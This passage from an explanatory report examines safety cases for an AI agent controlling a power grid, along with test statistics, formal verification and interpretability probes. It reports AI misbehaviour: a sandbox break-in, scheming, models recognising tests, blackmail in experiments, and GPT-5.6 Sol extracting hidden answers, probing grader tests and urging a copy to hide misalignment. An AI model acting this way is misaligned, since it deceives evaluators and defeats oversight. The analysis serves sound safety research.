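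The arithmetic uses up the whole limit, leaving nothing for the dangers in the other rows, so the operator would need better figures. It also assumes that the interlock is as reliable when the agent errs as at any other time. Suppose that one dangerous command in 100 comes just after a storm has brought down a line that the interlock's map still shows as working, and that the interlock misses half of these commands. That gives 0.05 blackouts a year, or one every 20 years, which is 500 times the limit. Bench tests with a correct map would never reveal this problem. An engineer who had to write down what would defeat the second row might well find it, and could then add a sub-claim about how quickly the map is updated after a line goes down.

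Figures of this kind cover accidents better than attacks, because an attacker would choose the hour when the map was wrong. Safety engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases apart, despite efforts to combine them, according to Feakins and colleagues, who doubt that AI researchers can simply merge the two. The grid operator would at least need a separate argument about who could take control of the agent or send false readings to the interlock.

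### Cannot, could not succeed, would not try

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the arguments that safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm.

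The simplest argument for safety is that the model is unable to cause the harm. A model that cannot write working software cannot break into a power company's computers, whatever it or its users intend. The evidence comes from tests in which skilled people try to get the best possible performance out of the model, with extra training and tools where an attacker could supply them. A poor result shows very little if the testers did not try hard. The argument can also stop being valid even if the original model stays the same, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. Microsoft therefore commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver every three months or whenever performance has grown sixfold. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied made no firm commitment to a regular schedule. They also warn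 that an advanced system might conceal dangerous abilities, in which case a low score would no longer be evidence of inability.

An inability argument cannot rule out the main danger from the grid agent. The operator is buying the agent because it can open breakers, and anything that can open enough breakers can black out the country. An inability argument can support only narrower claims, such as that the agent lacks the skill to rewrite the interlock's software.

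A control argument needs evidence that the safeguards hold when a capable system is trying to defeat them. Developers gather it by red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet from inside their sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or to contact agents from which they are supposed to be cut off. Red-teaming shows only what those particular attackers could do, and a more capable model may find a gap they missed. OpenAI concluded from the break-in at Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. Monitoring is less effective, however, when a model's written reasoning does not reveal what the model is about to do.

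Some safeguards hold up better than others as models improve. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may become useless if the next model's reasoning omits its plans. An interlock that checks only the load on each line works the same way however capable the agent is, as long as the agent cannot bypass it.

If a system is capable of harm and could get past the safeguards, the case has to rest on alignment. The evidence would be consistent behaviour across many situations, records of how training shaped that behaviour, and studies of the model's internal workings. All of this is hard to interpret. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training cut the risk of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unapproved aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but 1% is a very high rate for a power network. If 1% of the grid agent's actions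 involved scheming, there would be 10,000 such actions a year. As models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, and alignment becomes more important as a model gains broader access in deployment. This is a problem for consequential roles, because giving a system more freedom to act usually means loosening the restrictions that a control argument depends on. The safety case then depends more on alignment, where the evidence is weakest. The grid operator can partly avoid this by keeping the interlock in place however much freedom it gives the agent.

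Most real cases will combine the arguments. Multiplying their probabilities, as the grid example does for the agent and the interlock, is justified only if the arguments fail independently. They could fail together, because a model that was trying to deceive its developers might both pass the alignment tests and look for holes in the safeguards.

### What mathematical proof can add

A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases that nobody has tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending formal verification from ordinary software to AI systems that act in the world. A mathematical world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a mathematical safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world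 model is accurate.

Suppose three lines on the grid connect two regions and share a load of 180 megawatts equally. Each carries 60 megawatts and can safely carry 100. The world model contains the equations for how load shifts when a line opens, and the specification is that no line may carry more than 100 megawatts. If the agent opens one line, the other two carry 90 each, so the interlock allows it. Opening a second would put all 180 on the last line, so the interlock blocks it. A verifier could establish that the interlock's software decides correctly for every combination of loads, including those that no engineer would think to test.

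Now suppose the day is very hot, and the lines can safely carry only 85 megawatts each. If the world model still uses 100, the interlock will allow the first line to open and the other two will overload. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false. The specification can also be incomplete. An agent that never opened a breaker would satisfy this one while leaving damaged lines live.

Engineers can already prove well-defined properties of code, such as that an interlock refuses a certain class of command, or that an access rule never gives an agent permission to edit its own logs. Containment software is a natural candidate for such proofs because its job is narrow and its designers can state it exactly. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on how well they show that their protections against theft and escape are sufficient. Amazon got the highest score because it uses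 formal methods to verify some of its protections, but that score was only 50%.

Nobody can prove that a frontier model will behave safely in general. No mathematical definition of "causes no serious harm" covers everything people might ask such a model to do, and its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that no one designed individually. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that these methods are practical even for simpler software. A more realistic plan is to prove something about the gate through which the model's actions must pass, as with the interlock.

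Critics of the wider proposal focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and that for many of the most serious threats nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough for strong guarantees. How serious this problem is depends on the use. Engineers have good equations for the flow of power through a network and can measure the temperature of a line, but they have nothing comparable for how a new pathogen would spread or how millions of people would respond to persuasive messages. The guaranteed-safe approach is therefore most promising for bounded physical systems and least promising for some of the catastrophes that people worry about most.

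The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one part was to build a shared language and platform for world models, specifications and proof checking. A second part would use frontier AI to help experts build the world models and to train systems that could be verified, and ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for this work. ARIA also sought teams to apply the results, for example in energy networks.

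ARIA has since moved the programme away from its original machine-learning plan, expanded the work on the platform, and made cybersecurity the main focus of the applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, followed in May. In it, Nora Ammann, who took over the programme from Dalrymple, presents a second version of the programme's thesis as an evolution in its thinking. Cybersecurity suits proof better than most fields because much of what has to be modelled is itself software. But the change probably means a longer wait for evidence that the approach works on something like a power grid.

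### What developers have committed to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve AI companies' published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall was in measures at least one competitor had already put in writing.

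The twelve companies' median score for assurance against loss of control was 6%, the lowest of the areas that the study groups under risk treatment. The study uses "assurance processes" to mean affirmative evidence of safety that a company would offer once its security and its safeguards against misuse were no longer enough. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI had listed properties that a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but had not defined a measurable threshold for them. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that such evidence depends on assumptions, and it did not state the assumptions behind any particular process.

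Several other results bear on whether these companies could write a safety case. None of them had defined how much risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't give the probability of such harm that it would tolerate, which a safety case needs for its top claim. No company had set a precise target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them, so no test result could count as a failure.

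The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The criteria come largely from a risk-management framework that some of the same researchers had proposed, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Still, the researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, goes further. It states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation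 or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The timing of a safety case matters as much as its content. Most work on AI safety cases concerns the decision to deploy, but agents can do harm while developers are still training them, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The guidelines, however, cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not extend to internal or external deployment. By November OpenAI had, by its own account, introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

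In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the habit of listing risks and answering them one at a time. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even when safeguards stop it. That would help a reader of the safety case, because a blocked attempt is evidence for the control argument and against the alignment argument, and a log of only successful attacks would omit it.

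### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The danger had been present in the design for decades. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, which Haddon-Cave regarded as the best opportunity to prevent the accident. But those involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the safety case as a way to document that. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as an independent adviser, did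 not prevent these failings.

People writing a safety case start with the conclusion and look for support, and an organisation that has already scheduled the deployment gives them a strong reason to find it. Engineers call the result "paper safety". A frontier AI developer with a launch date is in much the same position. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticises safety cases for their "epistemic effects", meaning their effects on how people reason, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case, when done properly, is to collect evidence about risk.

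Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases too often amount to the claim that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. They propose starting the case before training and maintaining it until the system is retired. A developer might first remove dangerous material from the training data, find that some remains, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. If users can sometimes get round the refusals, it would add another safeguard. At each step it would log the danger, the risk that remained and the name of the person who accepted that risk. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe.

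They are right that the claim is weak, but the comparison with engines makes AI development seem more exact than it is. An engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker turbine blade will be, whereas a developer who filters training data can only estimate the effect on behaviour and then test for it. A record of a model's whole life would show care and help to explain later faults, but it cannot support the case for safety as strongly as it does in aviation.

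Another remedy is to give someone the job of attacking the case. OpenAI's guidelines include this, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and the company must be ready to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

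Some AI researchers would go further and have decision-makers read the safety case alongside a full "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but it is a weaker objection to organised dissent, which the Nimrod team plainly lacked.

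Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to read and written as far as possible by the people who use the equipment. For the grid agent, that means involving the controllers who work through storms and know how often the network map is wrong. The operator could also agree in advance which findings would make it withdraw the agent, such as one dangerous command getting past the interlock or more than ten being blocked in a year. Putting those conditions in writing makes it much harder to explain away a bad result after the agent is in service.

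## What tests can show about rare and concealed failures

The safety case for the grid agent depends on figures such as one dangerous command in 100,000 actions. To support such a figure, the operator needs to run enough tests, and the agent has to behave in them as it would on the live network. The operator can work out how many tests are enough with simple statistics, but showing that the agent would behave the same way on the live network is much harder, especially if the agent can tell when it is being tested.

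### How many clean trials it takes

If the agent fails in a fraction p of its actions, it completes one action safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent actions with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who have watched n actions without a failure want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

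(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300,000 actions can claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than once in 100,000 actions. A good simulator can run 300,000 trials, so testing can support the safety case's figure for dangerous commands.

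Confirming the operator's limit for national blackouts by testing is impractical. The limit is one blackout per 10 billion actions, which would take 30 billion trials without a failure to confirm, or 30,000 years of service at one million actions a year. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 billion trials. Even an agent ten times safer than the limit has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30 billion trials.

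The operator can reduce the number of trials needed by limiting the damage the agent can do. Suppose engineers restrict the agent so that no single action can cause more than $50 million of harm, for example by letting it switch only lines that each serve a small area. The loss budget is still $5 million a year, but that now allows one failure every ten years.

| | No cap on harm | Harm capped at $50 million |
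|---|---|---|
| Worst loss from one action | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Loss budget | $5 million a year | $5 million a year |
| Failures allowed | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 years |
| Failures allowed per action | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Clean trials needed | 30 billion | 30 million |
| Years of service needed | 30,000 | 30 |

A computer that simulates one action per second would take just under a year to run 30 million trials and about 950 years to run 30 billion.

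Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the danger depends mainly on the storm, 30 million actions from 300 simulated storms are closer to 300 trials than to 30 million. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above one in 100 storms. With 20 storms a year, the agent could still fail once every five years, twice as often as the capped limit allows.

The test conditions also have to be realistic. If one action in a million occurs in conditions that the simulator gets wrong, trials without failures are no evidence about those actions. The agent could fail every time, causing one failure a year, ten times the limit. Running more trials on the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

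Finally, the cap works only if losses simply add up, so that a thousand failures costing $50 million each are no worse than one costing $50 billion. This may not hold if the failures happen at the same time. When several regional copies misread the same storm, repair crews cannot reach every fault at once, and the combined faults may overload the lines between regions and cause the national blackout that the cap was meant to prevent. The operator therefore needs separate evidence that the cap holds for combinations of actions. The interlock could provide some, because it checks each command against the state of the whole network.

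### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

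Testers could instead repair faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli of NASA tried this with data from an earlier experiment. The program had failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the software would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

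They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure falls from 1.1 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one that handles one input a day. The grid agent acts about twice a minute, so simulation helps more in testing it than it would in testing an autopilot.

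Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After one year without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another year without failing, and a one in ten chance of running for another nine.

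An engineer who has time to test a system for only a thousand hours, but wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure, must essentially believe the claim before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's record as one possible source of that belief. If all n of a developer's earlier systems met the target, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. That is far less confidence than a claim about national blackouts needs, and it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones.

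Another option is to have a different team write a second program that checks the first. In experiments, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the two programs failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail. The grid operator would face the same problem if it bought a second AI model to check the agent.

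Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

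In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant asked why the test fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a test of that size would expose the public to the risk it is supposed to measure. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die during the test.

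Strigini, whom Derek Jones (2025) quotes in the same discussion, defended the original conclusion and noted that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. AI developers break this assumption whenever they update a model. Strictly, testers should then restart their count from zero, unless they can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests, but that doubt had shifted to the test equipment, including the software that judges whether each result is correct. They also denied having set a numerical limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate, although other authors often credited them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system,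 and a protection device with a few lines of code is far easier to validate than a national air traffic network. The grid agent's interlock resembles the protection device, which is a good reason to make the blackout claim depend on the interlock as much as possible.

### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to bypass safety training. When they took one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at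 least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The share for Olmo-3-7B, which did best, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and with this many answers per request, even its rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests by error alone. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was considerably more accurate than that, but estimating rarer failures would require an even more accurate one.

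Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version and correct for the difference in how often the two versions give each answer. If the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten, each such answer counts as one thousandth. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would give that answer about 50 times. Those 50 count as 0.05 in total, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

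In their experiments, this method matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave when the public uses it.

Importance sampling can fail badly if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the correction factors for such failures become extremely large, which makes the estimate unstable or causes it to collapse. An unsafe version of the grid agent might constantly open the wrong breakers but rarely leave a damaged line connected. Testers could then produce a precise estimate that almost entirely omits the risk of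 damaged lines staying connected.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes extrapolation as the main alternative. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first measures the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even when p is tiny. It then converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest. The statistics of extreme events suggest that the top score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the paper extends that line to the number of queries expected after release.

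The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time across all the misuse settings they tried, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

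The forecasts assume that queries after release resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues were able to check their forecasts against real results at scales up to a thousand times larger than the test, but an operator who extrapolated to one failure in 10 billion actions would have no results to check against. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tries to make such forecasts more accurate by giving the model extra training that makes its worst risk scores easier to predict. That could give the operator better evidence, though an agent whose failures are predictable may still fail too often.

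These methods are most useful for moderately strong claims. If the reduction in trials that Angell and colleagues found also held for the grid agent, testers could check the limit of one dangerous command in 100,000 with about 15,000 to 30,000 trials instead of 300,000.

### Why good behaviour cannot prove that nothing is hidden

All these estimates assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this assumption fails for some of the most serious dangers. Their argument has five steps:

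1. A behavioural test records only what a model does during the test.
2. A model may have a harmful trait, such as an aim its developers never intended, that does not affect everything it does.
3. Such a model might suppress the trait whenever someone is testing it.
4. A model that suppresses the trait completely leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
5. If two explanations predict a record equally well, the record gives no reason to prefer either of them.

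No record of good behaviour, however long, can therefore prove that the trait is absent. The rule of three does not solve this problem, because it applies only to trials under realistic conditions. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in real use, so even 30 billion trials would show only how it behaves when tested.

Most people agree that tests record only behaviour and that evidence has to favour one explanation over another, but they disagree about how well a real model could hide a trait. The model would have to recognise every test, or act only on a signal that testers never happen to give. It would also have to avoid mistakes, because testers can catch a model that sometimes slips.

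Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden aim. If the test programme has a 90% chance of exposing such an aim, a clean result lowers the operator's estimate to about 1%. If it has only a 10% chance, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 9%. If it has no chance, the estimate stays at 10% however long the tests go on. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how good the model is at hiding its aim, which the same tests cannot measure.

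Seth and Sankarapu apply their conclusion only to high-consequence claims that something is absent, such as hidden objectives or deception. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, including limits on demographic bias and robustness to specified kinds of input. Tests can also show that a model has a capability, since completing a task demonstrates the ability to do it. Their best example of good practice is AI Verify, a testing toolkit from Singapore, because tests can support most of the claims it covers.

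Seth and Sankarapu also answer the objection that aviation relies on tests and safety cases without inspecting anyone's thoughts. They reply that aircraft fail in comparatively well-understood ways and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas frontier AI has no comparable limits. This is convincing for a general-purpose assistant with internet access, but weaker for the grid agent, because the interlock checks every command. They accept that controls of this kind limit risk even when a model is misaligned, as long as the controls work.

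### Models that recognise tests

Concealment is a practical problem only if models can distinguish tests from real use, and several sources report that they can. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from several developers faced a conflict between their goals and their instructions. The models distinguished test settings from deployment, and some resorted to blackmail or leaked information. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation itself. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching.

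Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, makes improved test results hard to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a fall in scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Better recognition of tests could by itself produce a fall that large. For example, a model might scheme in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it went from recognising none of the tests to recognising nine in ten, its measured rate would fall from 10% to 1%, while its rate in real use would still be 10%.

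Researchers can look for this effect by comparing runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it does not. The comparison helps only if the model writes down what it has noticed, because a run in which it recognised the test silently would be counted as one in which it was fooled.

The operator can make tests and real use harder to tell apart. While people are still carrying out the commands the agent proposes, the agent works with live data from the network. Later, the operator could inspect randomly chosen commands closely, without the agent being able to tell which ones. An agent that behaves well only when someone might be watching would then have reason to behave well all the time. Rare emergencies, when the agent could do the most harm, would still be hard to test because nobody can convincingly stage the collapse of a national grid.

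Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks to serve a very long-term goal. He also said it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. These statements are compatible because a system would need much more skill to pursue a long-term goal in secret than to take a shortcut on its current task.

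### When the score depends on how testers treat cheating

A model can also spoil a test openly. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the number of hours skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score.

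METR reported in June 2026 that the result depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

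Each way of scoring the attempts that involved cheating has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. This method may also overstate that ability, because any cheating METR missed counted as a success. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the estimate extremely uncertain. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a way round a test is also a worrying skill.

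Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the standard method, Sol appears roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because METR relied partly on OpenAI's data, their agreement is weaker support than two independent assessments would be.

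The grid agent could distort a simulation in the same way. If the simulator stopped counting customers without power once a whole region had gone dark, the agent could improve its score by blacking out the region. Engineers who looked only at the scores would record a success. They need to examine how the agent achieved its best results as well as its worst. They also need to decide before testing how they will score a run that exploits a fault in the simulator.

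METR found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. This inference is stronger for clumsy misconduct than for careful misconduct, because the known incidents are those the model failed to hide. They included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

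METR concluded that it may become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded misconduct could mean that training has made the model safer or better at hiding. METR considers it impossible to tell which from a traditional test before release, and argues that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

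### Evidence from inside the model

A difference between two models that behave identically might still show up in their internal computations. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with a blind audit. Its researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and separate teams tried to discover it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with tools for examining the model's internal workings did materially better than a team without access to the data.

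The audit is valuable because the researchers knew what objective they had planted, whereas they never know the right answer with an ordinary model. But the teams differed in their access to data as well as in their tools, so the comparison cannot show how much the tools contributed. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that emerges by accident. Even if auditors found the planted objective in ten audits out of ten, they could not rule out a miss rate of one in four at 95% confidence.

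The simplest tool of this kind is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. Seth and Sankarapu report that probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite Yin and colleagues (2025), who used probes to study models that reason at length before answering. The probes showed that a model's internal tendency to refuse a harmful request could drop sharply partway through its reasoning, before the change appeared in its final answer.

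The value of such a probe to the grid operator depends on how rare deception is. If 100 of the agent's million actions a year were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 honest actions, so only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. A small team could investigate the resulting alarms, about 28 a day. The team would usually be too late to stop a fast cascade, but it could discover within days that the agent was deceiving the operator, who could then withdraw the agent.

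The calculation assumes that the probe works as well on the grid as it did in the laboratory. Researchers train probes on examples of deception they construct themselves, and a new model may represent deception differently. Developers could also, deliberately or not, train a model so that the probe classifies its activations as honest, without changing the model's behaviour.

More ambitious methods have had disappointing results. Sparse autoencoders try to break a model's activations into separate, understandable features. In several studies that Seth and Sankarapu cite, they performed worse than simple probes on practical tasks. One problem is that a model can store more concepts than it has units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. According to Seth and Sankarapu, Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, while Anthropic's researchers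 argue that audits for hidden objectives are becoming practical.

Because any single method can mislead, Seth and Sankarapu propose using three kinds of internal evidence together to test a narrow claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A probe would have to rank a relevant case above an irrelevant one at least 95% of the time. In activation patching, researchers replace some of the model's activations with those from another input to find which parts cause the refusal. Comparing the model before and after safety training would show whether the mechanism came from that training. An independent body would set minimum standards in advance, and the checkers would publish the outcome even if they could not reproduce the developer's results.

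Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller-scale patching are already feasible in secure computing environments for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For frontier models with more than 405 billion, the full set of methods remains a goal. They would substantially revise their view if, over two or three years, internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at identifying models that only appear to be aligned. If the pilot fails, they would want regulators to ask developers to prove narrower claims.

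The grid operator should ask for internal evidence where it exists but not depend on it. If a probe detects deception, that is a reason to withdraw the agent, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that the agent is not deceptive, because nobody yet knows how often probes miss deception in a system like this one.

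## Choosing who checks and what they may see

The grid operator can test how the agent switches breakers, but it needs others to examine how the developer trained the underlying model and what earlier versions did in internal use. Its trust in their findings should depend on who they are, what the developer lets them see and what they may publish.

### Four kinds of checker

The developer knows its model best. It holds the training records and can test a new version the same afternoon, but it also wants the model to be found safe, so it has little reason to look for ordinary mistakes in a result it likes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's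 small sample and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion, though it still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

A paid outside firm can usually supply specialists quickly. An engineering company that has tested protection equipment for decades would probably be the best judge of the grid agent's interlock. But such a firm wants to be hired again, so its incentives depend on who pays. It may lose a client by writing a harsh report if the agent's vendor pays, or by missing a fault if the operator does.

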